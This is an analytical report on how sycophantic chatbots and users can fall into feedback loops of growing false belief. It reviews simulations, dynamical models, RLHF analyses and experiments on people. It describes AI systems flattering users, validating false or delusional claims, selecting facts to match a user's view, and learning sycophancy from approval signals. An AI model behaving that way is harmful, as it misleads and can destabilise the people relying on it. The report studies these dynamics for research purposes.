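The limit of about 1% qualifies the paper's title, which refers to delusional spirals "even in ideal Bayesians". The high rates, up to one half, occur only among naive users, who apply Bayes' rule perfectly but to a false picture of the chatbot, like the users in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. When the fabricating sycophant validates, its reply contains only the user's last opinion, but the naive user treats it as new evidence about the world. In effect, the naive user makes the same mistake as someone with persuasion bias, but because of ignorance rather than poor reasoning.

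Whether such a user is ideal depends partly on what "ideal" means. Someone who has never heard of sycophancy has no obvious reason to expect it, and participants in the experiment that PsyPost describes did see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. But a user who gave flattery zero probability, and so could not learn from even a hundred rounds of suspicious agreement, would be rational only in a narrow sense, because no amount of evidence can change a probability of exactly zero.

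Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how well real people could resist a validating chatbot. The naive user is not such a bound, since anyone who ignored the chatbot would do better. The informed user is a reasonable one, but it implies only that about 1% of conversations might go wrong. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase can matter at scale, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a fair reply, though the simulations don't show how many real conversations resemble the simulated ones.

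The paper's causal finding does not depend on this dispute. With the user's reasoning held constant, more sycophancy produced more spirals in naive users, and random fabrication produced fewer spirals than sycophantic fabrication.

### One claim, voiced at random

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the model's simplicity as its biggest limitation, since it reduces a complex belief to a yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues intend the question only as an abstract stand-in, and a model with one question is much easier to understand than one with fifty. The more serious problem is that the model's user starts out undecided, while few people are undecided about an outlandish claim.

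Chandra and colleagues report that a user with a stronger initial belief in the truth spirals less often, but that the differences between conditions stay the same. At π = 0.8, a naive user who starts at 50% has a 44% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood. The chance falls to 10% for a user who starts 69% sure of the truth, 0.8% for one who starts 84% sure, and less than 0.01% for one who starts 94% sure. Taken literally, the model predicts that Brooks would almost certainly not have come to believe in his levitation machine.

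Perhaps he came to that claim step by step, with each new claim seeming about as likely as not once he had accepted the one before it. A series of models could then lead from a remark about numbers to levitation, with each model starting at even odds after the last ended in a false belief. Nobody has simulated this, and doing so would require explaining where each new claim comes from.

The sceptical user is so safe partly because of the assumption that people voice opinions in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 94% sure of the truth brings up the false answer in only about one round in eighteen, so the chatbot can seldom support it. The assumption is doubtful, since people often talk about what worries them, however unlikely they think it is. If the user brings up the false answer in every round, then at π = 0.8 the chatbot supports it 88% of the time whatever the user believes,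 and someone who started 94% sure of the truth would need only about 25 rounds, on average, to become 99% sure of the falsehood.

People could also depart from the assumption in the opposite direction, by always stating the answer they think more likely. That would strengthen the pull near the middle, because a user with 45% confidence in the truth would voice the falsehood every time instead of 55% of the time. It would not change the threshold of 1/6 for a self-sustaining false belief, because a user who is nearly certain voices the same answer under either rule. What users choose to say therefore matters most while they are still undecided or sceptical. An anxious user who keeps asking about a fear may be in more danger than one who half believes it and rarely mentions it.

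### Other people and other sources

The simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) criticise all earlier models of delusional spirals for this, including one by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with its user's satisfaction. They simulated a social network in which each person talks to a chatbot and is also drawn towards their neighbours' opinions.

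Friends' influence did not free the network from the false belief, because everyone was talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The network escaped when the researchers turned some of the best-connected people into "teachers", who move steadily towards the truth and ignore what their neighbours think. If the teachers shared the false belief at the start, a few who learned quickly did better than many who learned slowly, for a fixed budget. However, the escape is partly built into the model, because the teachers' conviction and their pull on their neighbours grow without limit, so they are bound to prevail eventually.

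If the user in Chandra and colleagues' model hears from an impartial source of the same quality instead of the chatbot in some share of rounds, the effect is the same as reducing π by that share. To bring the effective value down to 1/6, the user would have to get two thirds of their information elsewhere at π = 0.5, and nearly four fifths at π = 0.8. With a factual sycophant at π = 0.8, slightly under half would be enough. Occasional outside information slows a spiral in this model but does not prevent a false belief from sustaining itself.

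A single strong source can do more than many weak ones. If the user is 99% sure of the falsehood, one verdict that is 99 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right brings them back to even odds. Ghosh and colleagues likewise find that outside evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback. Gemini's verdict may have had this effect on Brooks. But a naive user who then returned to the old conversation would start over, with the same 44% chance of a spiral at π = 0.8. To be safe, they would also have to change their mind about the chatbot.

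## Loop gain, saturation and fixed points

The naive users that Chandra and colleagues simulated forget nothing, and every reply moves their log-odds by the same amount, so their confidence can keep rising towards certainty for as long as the conversation lasts. In another family of models, from physics and control engineering, conviction fades unless something renews it, and each party's response to the other has a ceiling. These two assumptions let us calculate when a belief grows, where it stops, and how much it takes to weaken it again.

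### Influence with a ceiling

The ceiling comes from research on groups. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, describe how people who already agree can push each other further out. Each person has an opinion *x*, positive on one side of an issue and negative on the other, which changes at the rate:

*x*′ = −*x* + *K* × (sum of tanh(*αy*) over current contacts)

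The prime marks a rate of change, and *y* is a contact's opinion. The first term makes the opinion fade towards neutral if nobody supports it. The S-shaped function tanh is nearly equal to its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. Because of this levelling off, called saturation, a fanatic has only slightly more influence than someone who is merely convinced. *K* is the strength of social influence, and *α*, which Baumann and colleagues call controversialness, sets how moderate an opinion can be and still have nearly full influence.

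Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose opinions started out evenly spread between −1 and 1, with *K* at 3. When *α* was 0.05, everyone drifted to neutral. When *α* was 3 and people chose contacts at random, everyone ended up on the same side, with opinions far beyond the starting range. If people preferred contacts who thought like them, two opposed camps formed. According to their formula, opinions in these settings switch from fading to growing at an *α* of about 0.54.

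In the model, more active users have more extreme opinions, as they do in real Twitter debates about abortion, gun control and Obamacare. This match only weakly supports the model, since strong opinions may lead people to post more.

Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020) reach a similar equation in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, starting from an objection to averaging. Under DeGroot's rule, two people pull on each other more strongly the further apart their opinions are, which the researchers call paradoxical. Saturating the exchange limits that pull. In their model, a person's attention to others counteracts their resistance to changing their mind. The researchers prove that opinions form even without evidence once attention passes a threshold, which depends on who listens to whom.

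### Two equations for one conversation

The smallest version has two parties. Let *u* be the user's conviction, from −1 (sure that the claim is false) through 0 (undecided) to 1 (sure that it is true), and let *b* be the chatbot's support on the same scale:

*u*′ = −*u* + tanh(*g*₁*b*)

*b*′ = −*b* + tanh(*g*₂*u*)

The user's gain *g*₁ is how strongly the user responds to support, and the chatbot's gain *g*₂ is how strongly the chatbot responds to conviction. This pair is a special case of the model by Bizyaeva and colleagues. Nobody has fitted it to conversations. The worked numbers from here on are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

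If both parties are exactly neutral, nothing happens, so neutrality is a fixed point. To see whether it is stable, suppose the user leans very slightly towards the claim. Both inputs are then small, and tanh makes almost no difference to them. If the chatbot adjusts quickly, its support is about *g*₂*u*, and the user's conviction changes at the rate:

*u*′ = (*g*₁*g*₂ − 1) × *u*

A small lean therefore grows if the loop gain, *g*₁*g*₂, is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. This is the same threshold as for the echoes that replace one another. If the two parties adjust equally fast, the lean's growth rate is √(*g*₁*g*₂) − 1, which changes sign when *g*₁*g*₂ = 1. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) restates the result for connected networks of any size, and adds that just past the threshold all parties settle on the same side.

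Saturation then decides where the growth ends. A conviction of *u* corresponds to a probability of (1 + *u*)/2.

| User's gain | Chatbot's gain | Loop gain | User's conviction settles at | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.66 | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.96 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 91% |

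Loop gain determines whether the pair leaves neutrality, but the limit on the user's conviction depends on how strongly the user responds to support. The last two rows have the same loop gain but settle at very different levels of conviction. In the fifth row, a sceptical user talks to a very sycophantic chatbot. The pair still leaves neutrality, but because the chatbot's support cannot exceed 1, the user's conviction cannot exceed tanh(0.5), or 0.46, however sycophantic the chatbot becomes. In the sixth row, the user responds strongly to support, so a mildly sycophantic chatbot is enough to move the pair away from neutrality, and the limit on the user's conviction is higher.

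Beliefs change slowly near the threshold. One unit of time here is how long an unsupported conviction takes to fade to 37% of its starting value. With both gains at 1.05, a small lean takes about 14 units to double, compared with 3.5 units when both are 1.2. With both at 0.9, a passing enthusiasm takes 7 units to halve, although it will eventually disappear. A researcher running a short experiment could easily mistake slow growth for slow decay, or the reverse.

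The threshold also depends on how fast both parties' convictions fade. If they fade at half the speed, the threshold falls to a loop gain of 0.25. *The Dynamics of Delusion* makes the same point about messages, whose influence accumulates if it hasn't faded by the time the next one arrives. A chatbot that keeps building on its own earlier replies would lower the threshold in a similar way.

The choice of tanh is arbitrary, but it hardly matters near the threshold. *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses a simple cubic term instead, on the grounds that a broad class of smooth, symmetric saturating functions behaves like it there. Far above the threshold, the choice does matter. Replacing tanh(*x*) with *x*/√(1 + *x*²), which also levels off at 1, leaves the threshold unchanged but lowers the result for two gains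 of 2 from 98% to 93%. A prediction of "98% sure" therefore depends partly on which curve the modeller picked.

### The log-odds version

Ghosh and colleagues built the most developed model of this kind in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, posted in June 2026. The model has one variable, *H*, the user's log-odds for the false claim. A positive *H* means the user thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

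The baseline case is a user who isn't talking to a chatbot. This user switches towards the false view at rate *r*₁ and back towards the truth at rate *r*₂, so the probability *p* of holding the false view changes at rate *r*₁(1 − *p*) − *r*₂*p* and settles at *r*₁/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). If *r*₁ is 0.4 and *r*₂ is 0.6, the user is 40% confident in the falsehood before any chatbot gets involved.

The chatbot adds feedback with strength *a*, the product of two gains. The echo gain is how strongly the chatbot returns the user's current belief, and the flattery gain is how much the user is swayed by having it returned. Converted to log-odds, the full equation is:

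*H*′ = *aH* + *r*₁(1 + 1/odds) − *r*₂(1 + odds)

"Odds" here means the odds the user gives the false claim. When the two rates are equal, at *r*, this simplifies to:

*H*′ = *aH* − *r*(odds − 1/odds)

The first term represents sycophancy, which pushes the user further in whichever direction they already lean. The second pulls them back to even odds. Near even odds, this pull is about 2*rH*, so neutrality becomes unstable when *a* exceeds 2*r*. Below that value, Ghosh and colleagues write, the user acts as "a rational Bayesian integrator", even with a flattering chatbot. Above it, they expect the user to become highly certain and possibly enter a delusional spiral.

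Passing the threshold does not by itself mean certainty, though. With *r* at 0.5, the threshold is a gain of 1, and confidence settles as follows:

| Gain *a* | Confidence settles at |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 74% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3.2 | 95% |
| 10.8 | 99% |

Chandra and colleagues use 99% as the standard for a catastrophic spiral. Reaching it would require a gain nearly eleven times the threshold, but a loop gain of 5.5 is enough in the two-variable model.

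The difference comes from the pull back to even odds, which grows in proportion to the odds and so becomes very large near certainty. This follows from the constant switching rates, but it is a strange assumption about delusion. Psychiatrists recognise delusions partly by how firmly people hold them against contrary evidence, whereas in this model the most certain people have the strongest tendency to doubt. If the pull weakened with conviction, the same gains would lead to much higher confidence.

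### Forks and sudden jumps

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's fixed points as one of its settings passes a critical value. The one at *a* = 2*r* is called a pitchfork bifurcation because of the shape of the graph of fixed points against gain, which is a single line at 50% until the threshold, where it splits into three branches. The middle branch is the old neutral point, which is now unstable, so a small push moves the system away from it. The two outer branches are stable, one at confidence in the falsehood and the other at equal confidence in the truth. A system with two stable fixed points is bistable, and its starting point or a chance push determines which one it reaches.

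In this model, sycophancy strengthens correct and false beliefs equally, and an undecided user is equally likely to end up with either.

A pitchfork bifurcation requires perfect symmetry, which real users don't have. Someone who starts out doubting an outlandish claim, for example, has an *r*₂ larger than *r*₁. Bizyaeva and colleagues explain that in their model, asymmetry disconnects the branches of the pitchfork. One stable branch continues smoothly on the side the user already favours. The other appears suddenly, and only at a higher gain, together with an unstable fixed point that separates the two outcomes. The appearance of a stable and an unstable fixed point as a pair is called a saddle-node bifurcation.

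For a user whose confidence without a chatbot is 40%, a self-sustaining false belief exists only once the gain reaches 1.68. It first appears at 72% confidence, well above the user's current level. At a gain of 2, the user ends up at 7% if they start below 61% and at 84% if they start above it. For a user whose baseline is 10%, the gain has to reach 3.13, and the false belief first appears at 78%.

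Left undisturbed, a sceptical user becomes more sceptical even as the chatbot gets more sycophantic, because it echoes their doubt. They come to hold the false belief only if something else, such as a manic episode, a persuasive video or a lucky coincidence, first pushes them over the dividing line. On this account, two people with the same doubts and the same chatbot may end up with very different beliefs because only one of them experienced such an event.

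### Valleys and noise

Ghosh and colleagues picture all this as a landscape in which the user's belief is a ball rolling downhill through something thick enough to stop it from overshooting. Stable beliefs are the bottoms of valleys and unstable ones are the tops of ridges. Below the threshold there is one valley, at even odds or on the side that the user's baseline favours. Above it there are two, and more gain makes both deeper. (Their published formula for the height leaves out a term that matters when *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ, but their later formula for a noisy conversation includes it.)

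The depth matters because real conversations are noisy. In the noisy version of the model, the chatbot cites sources it finds on the internet. Their reliability varies randomly around an average, and the user gives them some weight. Reliable sources push the user steadily towards the truth, while the random variation shifts the user's belief in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues ran this version 50 times for a user starting very near even odds, with a gain of 2.5 and a slight baseline tilt to the falsehood. Some runs ended in the false belief and others in the true one.

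The chance of recovering by luck depends steeply on the gain. With both rates at 0.5, the ridge between the valleys is 22 times as high at a gain of 2 as at 1.2. The estimates below use the noise level from some of the plots by Ghosh and colleagues and leave out any steady push from the sources. At a gain of 1.2, the noise is larger than the ridge, so the user wanders back and forth between mild belief and mild disbelief. At a gain of 2, the usual approximation for such escapes gives an average wait of about 100,000 time units, which is longer than a lifetime. One unit is roughly how long a user without a chatbot takes to drift most of the way back to baseline.

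### Why reversal costs more than prevention

Once there are two stable beliefs, the amount of evidence needed to move a user to one of them depends on what the user already believes. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Bizyaeva and colleagues describe it as a form of memory in which, after an opinion has formed, only a large change in outside input will switch it.

In one simulation, a single decision-maker received an input of 1 in favour of an option and formed a strong opinion. That input was then replaced by an equally strong one against the option. When the decision-maker's attention could rise only to 1, its opinion reversed. When attention could rise to 2.5, the original opinion survived.

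The log-odds model gives the same result for a user and a chatbot. Suppose the gain is 2, both rates are 0.5, and the user hears a steady stream of outside evidence against the claim. The strength of this evidence is the amount of log-odds it would remove per unit of time. Stopping a user who leans 55% towards the claim takes a strength of about 0.20. The required strength rises to 0.47 for a user who leans 62%, and to 0.90 for one who has already settled at 90%, which is four and a half times the strength needed at 55%.

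A single verdict works differently because it has to carry the user past even odds in one go, but the asymmetry remains. For a user at 90%, the verdict must be more than 8.8 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A verdict worth a factor of 7 would lower the user's belief to about 56%. An observer would probably think the user had come to their senses, but going back to the same chatbot would return the user to 90%. A slightly stronger verdict would send the user past even odds, and the chatbot would then push them towards rejecting the claim as strongly as it had pushed them towards believing it.

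Reducing sycophancy has a similar threshold effect. Suppose the user with a 40% baseline has settled at 84% under a gain of 2. If a developer lowers the gain to 1.7, the user's confidence falls only to 75%, and the developer might conclude that the remedy hardly works. At 1.65, the false belief no longer has a stable point, and confidence drops to 9%. A settled belief is also much easier to dislodge near the threshold. At a gain of 1.2 and equal rates, a stream of evidence of strength 0.08 is enough, less than a tenth of the strength needed at a gain of 2.

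### Selected facts as extra gain

A factual sycophant fits into the log-odds model with one change. Instead of having a fixed average reliability, its sources lean towards what the user already believes, and they lean more as the user becomes more convinced. In the equation, this turns the sources' push towards the truth into a term proportional to *H*, which adds to the gain. In one of the comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues, the addition is 0.5. A loop with a gain of 0.8, which would otherwise die out, then has a gain of 1.3, and an undecided user with equal rates ends up 78% sure of one answer or the other.

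They conclude that factual sycophants are harder to counter than ones that make things up, because demanding better sources doesn't help when every source is genuine. But their comparison partly guarantees this conclusion, because the fabricating chatbot in those plots has sources that push towards the truth on average and the factual one has none that do. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, where both chatbots start from the same two facts, naive users did better with the factual sycophant.

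The extra term does help to model informed users. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by a flattery gain close to zero, which makes *a* close to zero as well. But the added gain from selected sources depends on how much the user trusts citations, not on the flattery gain. A user who is unmoved by compliments but impressed by references can therefore still spiral if the added gain alone exceeds the threshold.

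### Friends who lower the gain

In the network model by Ghosh and colleagues, from July 2026, a friend pulls the user towards the friend's own belief with a force equal to the conformity strength *J* times the distance between them. Averaged over the network, contact with the well-connected "teachers" changes the gain from *a* to:

*a* − *J* × (average number of contacts) × (share of links that lead to teachers)

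Contact with grounded people thus has the same effect as a less sycophantic chatbot, and the teachers' own opinion adds a push towards the truth. When that push grows large enough, the false belief disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation. The predicted time of this collapse agreed well with simulations on several kinds of random network. The prediction failed on tightly clustered networks, where a person's friends mostly know each other, as they do in many real circles of friends.

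In one of the paper's illustrations, the listed settings give a gain of 1.0, but two stable states can exist only above 1.13. The untreated network therefore has only one resting point, so the simulation doesn't show an escape from a trap. That point is at 77% confidence in the falsehood because the users' own baseline leans that way. The teachers in the simulation pull people away from a mistake they would have made without any chatbot.

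In the single-user version of the equation, suppose one person with a gain of 2 and equal rates has settled at 90% on a false claim, and their friends, who don't use the chatbot, give it a probability of 10%. With *J* at 0.1, the value in the same illustration, it takes three such friends to remove the false belief's stable point.

This result depends on the assumption that Bizyaeva and colleagues object to, that a friend's pull grows without limit as the user drifts away. Friends are then most persuasive when they disagree most. In practice, a user at 90% may have stopped discussing the subject with them or decided that they don't understand it. If the pull saturated, or if *J* fell as the disagreement grew, it might take many more friends, or no number might be enough.

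### When the sycophancy itself adapts

The models so far keep the chatbot's gain fixed. Gallacher, in a 2026 preprint, lets it follow the user's satisfaction. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this speeds up delusional spirals and can produce sycophancy in a chatbot that was not built with it.

An invented example shows why an adapting gain could be dangerous. Suppose both rates are 0.5 and the gain is 0.8 + 0.3*H*², so that the chatbot grows more sycophantic as the user moves away from even odds. A small lean dies out because the gain near even odds is below 1, but a user who gets past 79% ends up at 96%. Someone who tested this chatbot with mildly opinionated users would measure a gain of 0.8 and conclude that it was safe. Bizyaeva and colleagues found a comparable threshold when they let attention rise with the strength of opinion. An input of 0.5 had little effect on their simulated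 decision-maker, but an input of 1 led it to form a strong opinion.

Chatbots adapt to approval mainly when developers train them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that rewards replies people prefer. They prove that this training increases agreement with false claims exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply earns one unit more reward than every correction. If the model originally agreed with 30% of false claims, training at unit strength raises that to 54%, and training at twice the strength raises it to 76%. A model that originally agreed with 1% would rise to 2.7% at the same unit strength, because there is little agreement for the training to amplify. In their experiments, such reward gaps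 were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every setup.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It later reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Approval from millions of users had thus influenced the loop gain in their later conversations.

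*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that better incentives might not undo this. Its chatbot learns from approval and can give either a sycophantic reply or an honest one. The chatbot's model of what people like is too simple because it requires the approval rates for the two replies to add up to 100%, so if people approve of agreement 60% of the time, they must approve of honesty 40% of the time. In reality the two rates are independent.

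Suppose users approve of 60% of sycophantic replies and 80% of honest ones, so honesty is the better policy. A chatbot that has always been sycophantic gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get 40%, and stays sycophantic. One that has always been honest gets 80% approval, estimates that sycophancy would get 20%, and stays honest. The chatbot's habits are therefore bistable, as the user's beliefs were earlier, with the dividing line at 75% sycophantic replies.

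| Approval of sycophancy | Approval of honesty | What the chatbot learns |
|---|---|---|
| above 50% | below 50% | sycophancy |
| below 50% | above 50% | honesty |
| above 50% | above 50% | whichever it started with |
| below 50% | below 50% | switches back and forth |

Honesty is the only possible result in the second row. A learner that could judge the two kinds of reply separately would become honest whenever honesty earned more approval, so the trap comes entirely from the faulty assumption. Xu and colleagues report reproducing the pattern in experiments with six families of language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Training may not give a commercial chatbot the same faulty assumption, because the people who design rewards can and do score accuracy separately from agreement.

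The users in *Epistemic Traps* never change either. If a spiralling user came to dislike being corrected, their approval of sycophantic replies might rise from 40% to 60%, which would move the chatbot from the second row to the first or third. Adding this change in approval to the log-odds equation would join the two loops, but the combined model would have even more unknown quantities.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

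Nobody has measured any of the gains or rates in the model by Ghosh and colleagues. They chose values that show each kind of behaviour, so their plots show that a loop of this form can trap a user, but not that any existing chatbot and user are near the threshold. Typical gains could be below or above it. If they are around half the threshold, delusional spirals need some other explanation, and if they are around twice the threshold, it is hard to explain why most chatbot users have not had a spiral.

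Measuring users' final confidence would not be enough to determine their gains and rates. When the two rates are equal, final confidence depends only on the ratio of *a* to 2*r*, so a user who settles at 90% might have a gain of 2 and rates of 0.5, or a gain of 4 and rates of 1. The two cases would differ in how fast confidence reaches 90%. Final confidence also cannot separate the echo gain from the flattery gain, and a developer can change only the first. An experiment would have to set the chatbot's replies independently of what the user says, and then measure the user's response. Two clusters of users, one convinced and the other dismissive, would not prove bistability, since the users may have differed from the beginning.

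A more specific weakness is that the model sets informed users' flattery gain near zero. The loop then cannot trap them through flattery, so the model assumes the benefit of awareness that it seems to demonstrate. But in the Bayesian simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some informed users still became nearly certain of a falsehood, and more did so with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one. If knowing about sycophancy only lowered the flattery gain from, for example, 1.5 to 1.2, a chatbot with an echo gain of 1 would still be above the threshold for a user with equal rates of 0.5, although the user's final confidence would fall from about 83% to 74%.

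## Experiments on each half of the loop

Experimenters have mostly studied one half of the loop at a time. They vary either how certain the messages sent to a chatbot are or how sycophantic the chatbot that people talk to is. A few have used a language model to simulate the user so they could run the whole loop.

### How chatbots respond to conviction

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, gave chatbots the same claims in different wordings. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"), and also put the last two in the third person ("the user believes that…"). It wrote every version both for and against the claim, which brought the total to 440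 prompts.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also graded every reply from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three related habits. The median score was 1 and the maximum was 11.

The table shows how each change in wording affected the odds that a reply would score above any given mark. The odds were calculated for this report from the published coefficients.

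| Change in wording | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| From a question to a plain statement | 16 times as high |
| From a plain statement to a belief | 2.4 times as high |
| From a belief to a conviction | 1.1 times as high |
| From "the user" to "I" | 1.2 times as high |

Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises steadily with the certainty a user expresses, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. In ordinary English, "early risers are healthier" sounds at least as sure as "I believe early risers are healthier", so the rise in sycophancy from the first to the second may have more to do with mentioning a person who holds the view. Changing "believe" to "am convinced" is the cleanest test of certainty, and it made little difference. The choice of chatbot mattered far more, as GPT-4o's odds of a higher sycophancy score were nearly five times GPT-5's.

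Since asking a question had a large effect, one possible remedy is to rewrite the user's statement as a question. When one model did this and a second model answered only the question, the odds of a higher score fell by about four fifths. Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic cut the odds by slightly less than half. Rewriting acts directly on the loop because it hides the user's certainty from the chatbot.

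This might not be enough in a long conversation. Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, and it still reassured him. His questions followed a long exchange in which he and ChatGPT had treated the discovery as real, whereas each prompt in the experiment started a new conversation. Dubois and colleagues caution that results may differ in conversations with many turns. They cite a 2025 study by Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi in which models were more likely to agree with users when they argued back, even with faulty reasoning. But a user who argues back gives reasons as well as showing conviction, so that result does not isolate the effect of conviction either.

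### How people respond to validation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on people that concern quarrels. It first measures how often 11 language models endorse what users have done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When given Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases.

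The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a single reply, which either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that took one of these two positions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right.

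People who received endorsement rated themselves higher by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes, and by 1.04 points in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human changed the effect on either rating.

These differences do not show how much validation raises conviction, because there was no neutral comparison. Going by the published figures, ratings after the live chat averaged about 5.2 with the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Endorsement may have raised people's opinion of their own conduct, criticism may have lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that neutral replies were hard to use as a baseline because participants often took them as approval, which suggests that a chatbot can validate a user just by failing to object.

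Talking to the endorsing chatbot in the live chat also made people trust it more and made them 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the feedback models, users who trust the chatbot more respond more strongly to its next reply, and users who return go round the loop more times. A single conversation could therefore raise the gain of later ones, even if it changed the user's belief only slightly.

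*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included the baseline that the quarrel experiments lack. The research, which found that one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did, consisted of three experiments with 3,285 people in all. According to PsyPost, the first split 1,083 Americans among four versions of GPT-4o. One had no special instructions, one affirmed the participants' views on gun control, one questioned those views, and one talked to them about owning cats and dogs.

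Participants rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. When given a choice, people preferred the sycophantic chatbots.

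Rathje and colleagues measured people's confidence separately from their positions, which makes their study especially relevant to the models. Their "attitude extremity" is distance from neutral, as in opinion dynamics, so someone who moves from mild to strong support for gun control becomes more extreme while still holding an ordinary opinion. The rating that Cheng and colleagues used is harder to classify. It measures how far people think they were in the right, not how confident they are in that judgement, and someone can be completely certain of having been only partly in the right.

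In one experiment, described in an abstract quoted by Human Progress, advice from a sycophantic AI model moved people away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. The 1,500 participants received advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The model was measurably sycophantic, offering more considerations on the side a person already favoured and using flattering language.

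A chatbot can lean towards a user's view and still weaken it. Suppose a user is 80% in favour of an option, and the chatbot gives them arguments that are 60% in favour, where a neutral user would get an even balance. The reply leans towards the user but is more moderate than their own view, so if they average the two, their support for the option falls. Chatbots that researchers instruct to affirm people may overshoot the user's view more often than chatbots that merely lean towards it.

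Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025) comes closer to the loop because it concerns repeated influence between people and AI. Cheng and colleagues cite it when they warn that feedback can entrench people's biases, especially as people do not realise how much AI can influence them. But a person's judgements can become more biased without the person becoming surer of any of them.

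### Running the loop with a simulated user

Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations to measure influence in both directions between user and chatbot. In each conversation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a given level of paranoia, and another played the chatbot as one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 pairings of paranoia level and character. The user always began by saying that colleagues had left them out of a lunch and wondering whether it was deliberate. A third copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

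To estimate the coupling, they used the paranoia in one party's message to predict the paranoia in the other's next message, controlling for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and how paranoid the responding party had already been. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. Both were clearly above zero, so each party responded to the other beyond the general upward trend.

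Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.17, which looks like a loop gain well below 1. But the product leaves out how much paranoia each party carries over from its own previous message. If that share is *k* for both parties, the gain with carry-over included, by this report's own calculation, is:

0.17 / (1 − *k*)²

The result is 0.67 if each party carries over 50% of its previous paranoia, 1.05 at 60%, and 1.87 at 70%. A modest difference in persistence therefore determines whether paranoia dies out or grows, so the two coupling coefficients alone are not enough to predict the outcome.

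Even if the carry-over were known, the result would be an average over six chatbot characters, some of which had instructions to make the paranoia worse. Such instructions can raise paranoia without any feedback, because a chatbot that reinforces paranoia from its first reply will tend to make the user more paranoid even if it ignores how the user responds. The coefficients are better evidence of mutual influence than the overall rise is, but they do not describe any chatbot that people use.

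In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbots no such roles and based their simulated users on real people's writing. They found 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. GPT-5-nano used five of each person's posts to imitate them in conversations with GPT-5, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. The study includes about 3,500 of these conversations, each 34 turns long, and others with simulated users based on people who posted in forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

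The outcome was DelusionScore, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a message is to have come from the first kind of forum. A classifier trained on about 2,250 posts produces the score. It rises when the content and style of a message resemble what people write about delusional experiences, so it is closer to a measure of extremity and does not measure how sure anyone is. It may also rise when only the topic changes. When two of the researchers judged 100 conversational turns themselves, the score matched their judgments 76% of the time.

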